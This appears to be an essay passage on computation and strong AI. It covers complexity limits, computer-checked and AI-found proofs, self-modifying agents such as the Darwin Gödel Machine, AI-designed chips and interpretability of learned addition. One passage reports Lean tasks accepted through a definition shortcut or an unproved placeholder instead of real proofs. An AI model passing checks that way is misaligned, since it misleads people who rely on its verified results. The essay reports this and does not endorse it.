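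The reply seems right that the difference is one of degree, but the difference may still be important. One test is whether more people would help. No individual could complete the work for one word piece from the larger model or check the truth table with 100 variables, but humanity could complete the first task. If all eight billion people on Earth divided it perfectly, each would perform 25 operations, and they would finish in about four minutes. Checking the truth table would take them about 50 trillion years, and adding one more variable would double that time.

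The right-hand column shows what one method requires, and a better one may exist. Researchers had long assumed that every method for determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true takes exponential time in the worst cases. The Chinese technology journalist 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that an OpenAI system proved this assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, false in October 2026. Turning such a proof into useful faster methods would take much more research.

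The distinction may also matter for Searle's room. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some generous length, with a suitable reply to each. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it, and no theorem about computability can show that a machine could never converse like a person. But the table would be much too large to fit in the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics say that his story misleads us because we picture the rule book as a table like this, which obviously understands nothing. A program small enough to exist would need ways to represent concepts, learn and reason, and these look more like the contents of a mind. If the critics are right, whether a program understands could depend on how efficient it is. Aaronson finds this idea very interesting but takes no position on it.

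### Processes that allow no shortcut

People often avoid a long computation by finding a shorter one with the same result. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result also gives 5,050. Wolfram thinks that many processes allow no such shortcut, and calls them computationally irreducible. The only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step.

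He came to this idea by running very simple programs, including one called rule 30. It starts with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s and works out each new row from the one above. If the cell above and to the left is 0, the new cell is 1 when the cell directly above it or the one above and to the right is 1. If the cell above and to the left is 1, the new cell is 1 only when both of the others are 0. Leaving out the surrounding 0s, the first six rows are:

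| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 11001 |
| 4 | 1101111 |
| 5 | 110010001 |
| 6 | 11011110111 |

A child could continue this pattern, but the first million rows contain about a trillion cells, and filling them in at ten seconds each would take more than 300,000 years. The middle of the pattern looks random, but some features are easy to predict. Every row from the third onwards begins with 110, because the rule always produces these digits at the left-hand edge, so we know how the millionth row begins without working out the rows before it. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls such regularities pockets of reducibility, and thinks that science consists largely of finding them.

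A computation can be irreducible without requiring exponentially more work as it gets longer. The work in rule 30 grows only with the square of the number of rows, and a computer can do a great deal of it. The claim that rule 30 is irreducible means that no shortcut could avoid this work.

This limit applies to machines as well as people. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a similar program's behaviour, then had it predict how new patterns would continue. It was usually right where the pattern was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. This is weak evidence about AI in general, since a larger network or a different kind might do better. Wolfram's main reason for thinking machines share the limit is his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the principle that most systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform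 equally sophisticated computations. If so, none of them can systematically predict what the others will do in fewer steps. The principle is a bold conjecture and hasn't been proved. It is very hard to prove that a particular process has no shortcut, as the long effort to settle P versus NP shows.

If Wolfram is right, a person and an AI system face the same irreducible computation, and the AI system can finish because it is faster. It could not give an explanation much shorter than the computation.

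In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons might make possible. Human brains have about 100 billion and can handle language in which words combine into phrases, while a cat's brain, with perhaps a thousandth as many, apparently cannot. A larger brain still could not avoid irreducibility, but it could probably use more pockets of reducibility at once. A human language has around 30,000 common words, whereas neural networks can already contain millions of clusters of activity that resemble concepts, most of them unnamed. A larger working memory would also allow more deeply nested thoughts.

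Such a mind could probably give us a rough version of its ideas, as an adult does for a five-year-old. But Wolfram also compares us to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". He suspects that reaching higher levels of abstraction depends partly on education and partly on what a brain can hold. This position is more moderate and more plausible than Deutsch's, although Wolfram's evidence is mostly analogy with animals and with neural networks that improve as they grow.

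### Proofs too long for one reader

Mathematical proofs illustrate these limits well because each step is supposed to be easy to check. Appel, Haken and Koch's proof of the four-colour theorem was the first famous proof that nobody could check in full by hand. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of the arrangements could occur in the smallest such map, which meant that no map needs five colours.

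In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Normally a proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read all of it and see that it is correct. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they had good reasons to think the machine and its program worked, much as physicists believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has to accept that mathematical knowledge can depend on experiment as well as reasoning.

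Paul Teller replied that surveyability helps people find out whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one, and that computers give people another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that hand calculations depend on experience too, because a mathematician who relies on one has to assume that whoever did it made no slips. Their objection is strong, since Turing apparently went wrong on the first move of his hand-worked chess game, and Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem survived for eleven years although anyone could survey it. For long calculations, a well-tested computer provides better evidence than a tired person. When nobody can survey a proof, people mainly lose the chance to learn why the theorem is true.

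Since then, mathematicians have developed much stricter ways to check proofs by machine. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in an exact language. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, the user types a statement and a series of instructions for proving it. Lean turns these into an object called a proof term, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the term against a short list of logical rules. Applying one of these rules takes no insight, so a person could perform any single step of the check.

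The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof.

### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

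On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. 杨 reports that the key was a new auxiliary equation and that a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. OpenAI published the Lean version with a proof the model had written in ordinary language.

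Mathematicians can at least read the prose version of the proof, but Lean doesn't guarantee that it's correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that current AI systems can't reliably translate between prose and Lean without changing the meaning, so the prose could be wrong even when the Lean proof is correct.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no prose version at first. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every input where the function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. (The inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.) Stating this in Lean takes only a few lines. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines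 of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The communities confirmed four things:

- Experts had carefully checked that the statement in Mathlib expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
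- Two independent tools found that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

A person can do the first of these by reading a few lines, but no one could do the last. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the complete proof, in the form the checkers read, takes up 61.6 billion bytes, or roughly that many characters. A person reading at 25 characters a second, about the speed at which an adult reads a novel, would need 78 years without a break just to look at them. The fastest checker finished in three minutes and 15 seconds.

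There is overwhelming evidence that the proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that no human has read the code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long" and says he still intends to do his best to understand it. Tao (2026) had warned in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain.

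Mathematicians do have an outline of the proof. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof has three stages. The first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that these sums would exceed the limit if the zeta function were zero at an input with a real part greater than ½. The third uses a symmetry of the function to exclude real parts below ½ as well, apart from the known exceptions. The last two stages are fairly well understood, and nearly all of the difficulty is in the first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of AI models, reduces the upper limit to thirteen claims in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

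All of this describes the first ten days. The title of an article by Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is too strong if "can't" means that they never will. Tao says mathematicians normally spend years finding better proofs of an important result and connecting it with the rest of their subject, which he considers the most valuable part of the process.

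Some short theorems have no proof that a person could read. No formula that a machine can evaluate gives, for every length of statement, a maximum length for the shortest proof of a provable statement. If one did, a machine could find out whether any statement has a proof by trying every string of symbols up to that maximum, and Church and Turing proved that no effective procedure can do this. So even if the formula grows as fast as 2<sup>*n*</sup> or much faster, where *n* is the length of the statement, some provable statements have only longer proofs.

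There is little reason so far to think the Riemann hypothesis is one of these. According to Landymore, Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the real figure was about 60,000. He had made no effort to keep the argument short and expected most of it to be unnecessary. Rubinstein lists a shortened proof dated 25 November, five days after the original.

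## Whether a strong AI must write its own instructions

People who doubt that a computer could have a mind often point out that somebody else decided how it works. One response is to require a strong AI to write its own instructions. Under the strictest version, it must design its own instruction set.

### Three things a machine could change

A machine could change its stored data (including any rules it has learned), its program, or its instruction set. The table compares a pupil doing long division with a computer running a language model:

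| | The pupil | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data and learned rules | The digits on the page, and any tricks the pupil has picked up | The text so far, and the weights |
| Program | The order of the steps in long division | The code that combines the weights with the text |
| Instruction set | Comparing, multiplying and subtracting small numbers, and copying a digit | The processor's operations, such as adding two numbers |

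The line between data and program isn't sharp, because a universal machine keeps both on the same tape. But an ordinary processor's instruction set is part of its circuitry, so no program can add a basic operation by writing to memory. A partial exception is the FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

Taken literally, the demand concerns only the instruction set. But people are usually bothered that a human decided what the machine would do, and the instruction set has little to do with that. The same processor can run a chess program or a word processor, neither of which the chip's designers wrote.

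### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the worry in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Later critics turned Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can *only* do what we order. Turing pointed out in a footnote to his 1950 paper that her sentence doesn't contain the word "only". He also quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who thought her remark left open whether someone could build a machine that would "think for itself", although the machines of the time did not seem to have this property.

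Turing agreed with Hartree, but he added that the machines Hartree discussed might, in a sense, have been able to think for themselves. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if some digital machine could think for itself, the engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" may contain the best support for the demand that a strong AI write its own instructions. In it, Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, though only slightly, since a large departure would produce random behaviour or pointless loops. If computing means following instructions perfectly, and intelligence means departing from them, then an intelligent machine seems to need the ability to replace its instructions.

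People do seem to replace their own instructions. A pupil who has to divide many numbers by 5 may notice, without being taught, that it is quicker to double each number and divide by 10. We would hesitate to call a machine intelligent if it could never find such a method. However, the new method consists of doubling numbers and moving a decimal point, which the pupil could already do. The example therefore supports requiring a strong AI to find new methods, but not requiring it to have new basic operations.

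### How fixed rules can govern changing ones

Turing noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it. If they do, they already cover everything that learning could do to the machine, so they never change. Turing accepted this, but explained that the rules that change during learning are less ambitious ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity".

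He gave the example of a machine that stores sentences and draws conclusions from them. It is built to carry out a command as soon as it classes that command as a well-established fact. When the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, the machine records that the teacher said so. If it has also recorded that everything the teacher says is true, it concludes that it should do its homework, and it starts.

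If the second record is replaced with "everything the teacher says before noon is true", the machine does nothing when the teacher gives the same order in the afternoon. Its behaviour changes even though the rule about carrying out well-established commands stays the same. The stored sentences can also be about how to reason. Turing's examples include a rule against using a method when another has proved quicker, and he thought the machine might produce some of these rules itself by generalising from experience.

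Turing had a practical reason for wanting a machine to learn. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people would have needed fifty years to write it. He proposed programming something like a child's mind instead, then educating it with rewards, punishments and orders in a symbolic language. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

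This explains what he meant by a departure from discipline. The learned rules can be wrong, and the machine can unlearn them, but the steps by which it stores and applies them are as disciplined as in any other computation. So his remark does not support the demand for a new instruction set.

Turing compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution stays the same. The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution includes an amendment procedure, which could be used to change the procedure itself. Perhaps a machine's most basic rules could change in the same way.

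Douglas Hofstadter considered this possibility in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He imagined a kind of chess in which the position of the pieces encodes both the rules and the rules for changing them, so a move can change either. But no move can change the fact that the players take turns or the way they read the board. Hofstadter called these fixed conventions the inviolate level, and thought that one lies beneath every such tangle of rules.

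A program's inviolate level is its hardware, and a person's is whatever physical laws govern the brain. Hofstadter wrote that a program cannot escape its own rules, just as a person cannot decide to stop obeying the laws of physics. If an unchanging level underneath disqualified a machine from being intelligent, it would disqualify people too.

### Why self-rewriting adds no new computable functions

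A program that rewrites itself can reach only results that some fixed program could also reach. The machine for adding one shows why. One of its rules is written on the tape of a universal machine as C01NS: in state C, if the scanned symbol is 0, write 1, do not move, and stop. Changing the 1 in this rule to a 0 gives C00NS. The program now turns 1011 into 1000 instead of 1100, so it no longer adds one.

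This edit changes the program but not the universal machine running it. A self-modifying program is one whose own rules cause such edits while it runs. Even if it made a million edits, until the last version had nothing in common with the first, the universal machine would still look up and apply rules in the same way. The whole history is therefore a single computation by one fixed machine, so a Turing machine can compute any function that it computes.

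A program that learns from a camera or from conversations gets further inputs, but a fixed program could receive them too. A person could also perform every step when a program rewrites itself, although they would have to erase and change the rules as well as their working, and might be completely lost by the hundredth version.

Self-rewriting doesn't need special hardware either. It is natural to think that a program can't contain a complete copy of its own text, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that it doesn't need to. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as the material that the instruction applies to. It works in English:

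> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this will write out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers can use the same trick to give any program access to its own full text while it runs. The program can then count its own lines, change some of them, and run the result.

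The theorem also limits automatic improvement. Suppose a mechanical method, M, turns any program into another. Using Kleene's trick, we can write a program that obtains its own text, applies M to it, and does whatever the resulting program would do. This program behaves the same before and after M changes it, so no mechanical method changes the results of every program. If M adds 1 to each program's answer, for instance, one exception is a program that never answers. M could still improve most programs or make them faster, which may be all anyone wants.

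### What a new instruction set changes

Like self-rewriting, a new instruction set adds nothing to what a machine can compute, as long as a person could work out the effect of each new instruction by rote. An existing computer can then imitate each one with a few of its own instructions. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, gives a limit on how much longer this makes a program.

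Let *x* be any string of symbols, and let *K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* on a universal machine U. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. For any other machine V,

*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. The reason is simple. To make U run programs meant for V, a programmer can put an interpreter in front of them, which is a program that works out what V would do. The constant *c* is the length of the interpreter.

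Suppose an AI system designs a machine V with a special instruction for printing the digits of π. A program for the first million digits might take 40 bits on V, enough for the name of the instruction and the number 1,000,000. If an interpreter for V takes 10,000 bits on an ordinary computer, that computer can print the same digits with a program of at most 10,040 bits, which is 251 times as long. But the interpreter never adds more than 10,000 bits, so it would lengthen a program that takes 8 billion bits on V by at most one part in 800,000.

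A new instruction set can't give every string a program shorter than the string itself. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter strings that could serve as their programs, counting the empty one, so at least one three-bit string has no shorter program. The same is true at every length, so a designer can only choose which strings get the short programs.

The theorem is about length and gives no guarantee about time. An interpreter may need dozens of steps to imitate a single instruction, which is the main reason engineers design new instruction sets.

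They also affect how easy a program is to read. *ISA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can program unfamiliar computers, includes one computer with a single instruction. It subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. To add 5 to a box that holds 7, a program can use a spare box that holds 0 and ignore the jumps:

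1. Subtract the 5 from the spare box, which now holds −5.
2. Subtract the spare box from the box that holds 7. Since 7 − (−5) = 12, it now holds 12.
3. Subtract the spare box from itself, so that it holds 0 again.

Subtracting and jumping are enough for any computation, if the memory is large enough. One of the tasks in *ISA-Bench* is to write an interpreter for the one-instruction computer that runs on that same computer. Another computer in the test has 11 instructions, including one for adding. It also needs three instructions for this sum, because it has to load a number before adding and store the result afterward. But its program is easier to understand than three subtractions, because the reader sees the word "add".

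Legibility matters to AI systems as well as to people. OpenAI describes its Jalapeño chip, which runs its models, as "a clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI". An AI system that designed instructions only for its own use might have no reason to make them legible to us, but it would probably still make them legible to itself.

### Whether a program can produce one more complex than itself

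Another objection to self-improvement is that a program can't create anything more complex than itself, so each version of an AI system could be no better than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI theory, discussed this objection in his 2008 essay "Complexity and Intelligence".

In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the premise is true and almost trivial. The complexity of *y* is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* without any input, so it can't be greater than the length of any particular program that does so.

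Yudkowsky answers that this does not prevent self-improvement, because a program's complexity is a poor measure of what it can do. In chess, a program that plays perfectly needs little more than the rules of the game and an instruction to examine every possible continuation. It would be only a few pages long, far shorter than a strong commercial program, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. A self-improving system can therefore get much better by finding faster methods, without increasing its Kolmogorov complexity.

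He also pointed out that the whole can be simpler than one of its parts. The laws of physics may be short enough to write on a sheet of paper, while a description of the Earth would be enormous, because specifying which part of the universe one means takes a lot of information. Similarly, a few lines of code can print every possible program in order of length. The list contains programs far more complex than the one that printed it, though someone would still have to pick out the good ones.

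The premise also applies only to a program without input. A system that reads books, runs experiments or throws dice keeps taking in new information, which it can use to produce programs of any complexity.

### Programs that improve their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a design called the Gödel machine. One part of its program works on its current task, and another part searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, and its goal. If the search finds a proof that a particular change to the program would serve the goal better, the machine makes the change. It can replace any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs.

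The Gödel machine rewrites its program but not its hardware, which stays as the axioms describe it. It also remains a theoretical design. By Gödel's theorem, some rewrites could be beneficial even though the machine cannot prove that they are. A more practical problem is that almost nothing useful about a real AI system can be proved. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might confuse a programming assistant if it was meant for a different set-up, even though the benefit of having one seems obvious.

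Their own system therefore replaces proof with experiment. It begins with one coding agent, which is a language model together with Python code that lets it use tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
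3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some of the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The first agent solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench, which come from real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work.

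These gains might have come just from trying many changes, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its descendants. That version did worse, which is fairly good evidence that the agents' changes to themselves made them better at making further changes. A version without the archive, where each change had to build on the latest agent, also did worse.

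But the agents never altered the language model's weights, and they could not change the cycle itself, including how it chose which agents to build on. This closely resembles Turing's arrangement, in which temporary rules operate within permanent ones.

Later systems can change some of the rules that earlier systems kept fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. All three systems work at the level of the program and run on processors with ordinary instruction sets.

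### Chips designed by AI systems

AI systems have begun to change hardware too, though mostly without touching the instruction set. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each one automatically, and builds on the best. Google used it on the description of a circuit that helps multiply matrices in its AI chips. AlphaEvolve removed some bits that the circuit didn't need, and engineers included the change in a forthcoming chip after checking that the results stayed the same. The achievement was modest, since Google's usual design software also found the unnecessary bits later.

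In the same project, AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the code for training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. By changing this program, AlphaEvolve was helping to produce its own successors.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in the Jalapeño chip. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). One new multiplier design takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. Overall, the models' changes shrank the circuits in the unit that works on lists of numbers by about 13% and in the unit that multiplies matrices by about 10%. OpenAI confirmed the improvements on the finished chip. Its models also improved parts of a leading AMD graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, speed and area.

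These systems change how a chip carries out each operation without adding to its instruction set. If they improve a multiplier circuit, for example, a person working through the old and new versions with a pencil would get the same answers from both.

AI systems can also design a whole processor for an instruction set that people have already chosen. An agent from the startup Verkor took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* compares the processor's performance to that of a cheap Intel processor from 2011, and notes that Verkor's processor had run only in simulation. In August 2026 another startup, Architect Labs, announced an AI chip called Redwood, which runs on an FPGA. Two people wrote the architecture specification, and the company's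 AI system did the rest in under two weeks.

AI systems have so far come closest to designing an instruction set with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor that the same company announced on 18 November. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) says that its agents worked on every stage, from the instruction set to the final layout. They based the processor on interaction nets, which represent a program as a web of connected nodes. The processor runs the program by repeatedly replacing pairs of connected nodes according to fixed rules. No two of these pairs overlap, so it can replace them in any order, or many at once, and get the same result.

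For example, one program looks for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. As an interaction net, it takes 3,183 replacements, but many can happen at the same time, so the longest chain has only 262 steps. A person doing all 3,183 replacements one after another, at ten seconds each, would take just under nine hours. The main difficulty would be keeping the drawing tidy.

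Architect Labs says that a cluster of four of Frostbite's small processing units did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) gives several reasons for caution:

- The average covers 25 test programs, and the agents had used ten of them to tune the design. On the other 15, the figure was 3.83.
- The conventional core was a modest one, similar to those that handle light background tasks in phones.
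- Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so the power figures come from models.
- Existing software won't run on it.

People also contributed more than the phrase "designed by AI" suggests. They chose the test programs, and interaction nets date from 1990, so the agents may have found the idea in the research papers they read first. But TechSpot reports that the agents came up with at least one feature nobody had asked for: idle units take work from busy neighbours and switch themselves off if there is none.

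| System | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Its whole program | Hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model | Weights, search cycle, hardware |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and some circuits | Instruction sets |
| OpenAI's models on Jalapeño | Circuits | What the circuits compute |
| Verkor's agent | A new processor | An existing instruction set |
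| Frostbite's agents | A new instruction set and processor | The hardware the agents themselves ran on |

The agents in the last row designed an instruction set, but it was not their own. They must have run on other computers, since Frostbite exists only in simulation.

### Whether the demand is reasonable

Designing an instruction set is not sufficient for strong AI. Frostbite's agents have already done it, and few people would say that this settles whether they have minds or general intelligence. It isn't necessarily hard, either. A short program could generate instruction sets at random, and it would soon find one that worked, because subtracting and jumping are enough for any computation. Designing a good one takes skill, but so do many other things that specialised programs can do.

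Writing its own instructions is not necessary for a strong AI either. Suppose a strong AI did run on instructions it had designed. An ordinary computer with enough memory could run the same AI through an interpreter and give the same answers, only more slowly. Someone who thinks only the first machine is intelligent would have to explain why the same conversation shows intelligence in one case but not the other.

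The best reply is that speed matters. A machine that took a thousand years to answer a question would hardly count as able to do what people can do, and a better instruction set might make it fast enough. This is a fair point about the ability definition of strong AI, but it shows only that the machine needs a fast enough instruction set, whoever designs it. Human engineers have been designing fast ones for decades.

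Taken strictly, the demand is also impossible to meet. A machine can design an instruction set only if it is already running on instructions it did not design. It could move to the new hardware afterwards, but the design would still have come from a process that ran on the old instructions. People didn't choose how their nerve cells work either, and we don't normally hold that against them.

The weaker demand that a strong AI be able to change its program is easier to defend. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence that this ability helps, though a fixed program that keeps changing its stored rules could in principle do the same things.

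But general intelligence does seem to require the ability to change stored data and learned rules. A machine that could retain nothing new would forget the beginning of a question before reaching the end, and it could never learn a game that its programmers hadn't heard of. The version of Lovelace's objection with "only" is also wrong about machines that learn, because their programmers may have ordered them to learn without knowing how to do what they have learned.

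## Procedures inside trained networks that no person specified

People design a neural network's layout and training rule, but training sets the weights, so the network can end up with a procedure that none of its programmers knows.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a programmer wants to predict bills at a café without knowing its prices. There are two old bills to learn from, £6 for two coffees and £7 for one coffee and two teas. The network multiplies the number of coffees by one weight and the number of teas by another, then adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and the training rule is:

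1. Work out the bill with the current weights and subtract it from the real bill. The difference is the error.
2. Divide the error by 5.
3. For each drink, multiply this figure by the number of that drink on the bill, and add the result to the drink's weight.

For the first bill the network's total is £0, so the error is 6 and a fifth of it is 1.2. There are two coffees on the bill, so the coffee weight rises by 2.4. The first four changes are:

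| Bill | Network's total | New coffee weight | New tea weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees, £6 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 coffee and 2 teas, £7 | 2.40 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| 2 coffees, £6 | 6.64 | 3.06 | 1.84 |
| 1 coffee and 2 teas, £7 | 6.74 | 3.12 | 1.94 |

After ten changes the weights are 3.01 and 2.00, close to the café's prices. The programmer never wrote the prices into the program, and the same program would have produced different weights from another café's bills.

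Training only makes a network fit its examples. If the only bill were £5 for one coffee and one tea, any two weights that add up to 5 would fit it. The rule would end at £2.50 for each drink if the weights started at 0 and 0, but would happen to end at the right prices if they started at 1 and 0. Engineers usually start large networks from random weights, so two networks with the same layout and examples can end up with different weights.

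Each weight in this network has an obvious meaning, but a single weight in a large network usually means very little on its own. The hard part is working out what billions of them do together.

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which Copeland reprints, Turing wanted the word "machine" to cover one that works although its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental. He eventually admitted only digital computers to his test, but the learning machine he proposed for them raised the same issue. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. A learning machine's teacher would mostly lack this picture, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and thought there were probably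 very many satisfactory solutions.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known procedure that researchers have recovered from a trained network is a method of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

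The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it had presumably memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had found a general method, which the researchers tried to identify by examining its weights.

An ordinary clock shows how it works. To add 9 and 5, put each number at its usual place on the dial. The 9 is 270° clockwise from the top and the 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the place of the 2. A network has no dial, so it represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Two standard formulas then give the cosine and sine of the total:

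cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270° and 150°, the cosine of the total is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours on the dial score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, where each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°, separates them:

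| Possible answer | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No other answer scores more than 1, so the right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. For inputs *a* and *b*, each circle contributes to the score of a possible answer *c* in proportion to

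cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Without the five key values of *k*, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95% of possible values, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also replaced the network's scores with ones from the formula, and the average error on new pairs fell by about four fifths.

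The network's accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, but its use of circles had developed gradually. The rise came only when training removed the remains of the memorised answers. Someone tracking only this accuracy would have thought the network was learning nothing for most of that time.

### Whether similar networks use the same method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that a small change to the network's design led it to a different method, which the paper called the pizza; it called the method above the clock. In the pizza method, the network adds the coordinates of the two points instead of their angles, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. For 9 and 5 this is the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 on the dial. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. For example, 10 and 4 also make 2, but their coordinates cancel out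 and leave no direction. A network with many numbers and several circles can mostly avoid this, because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

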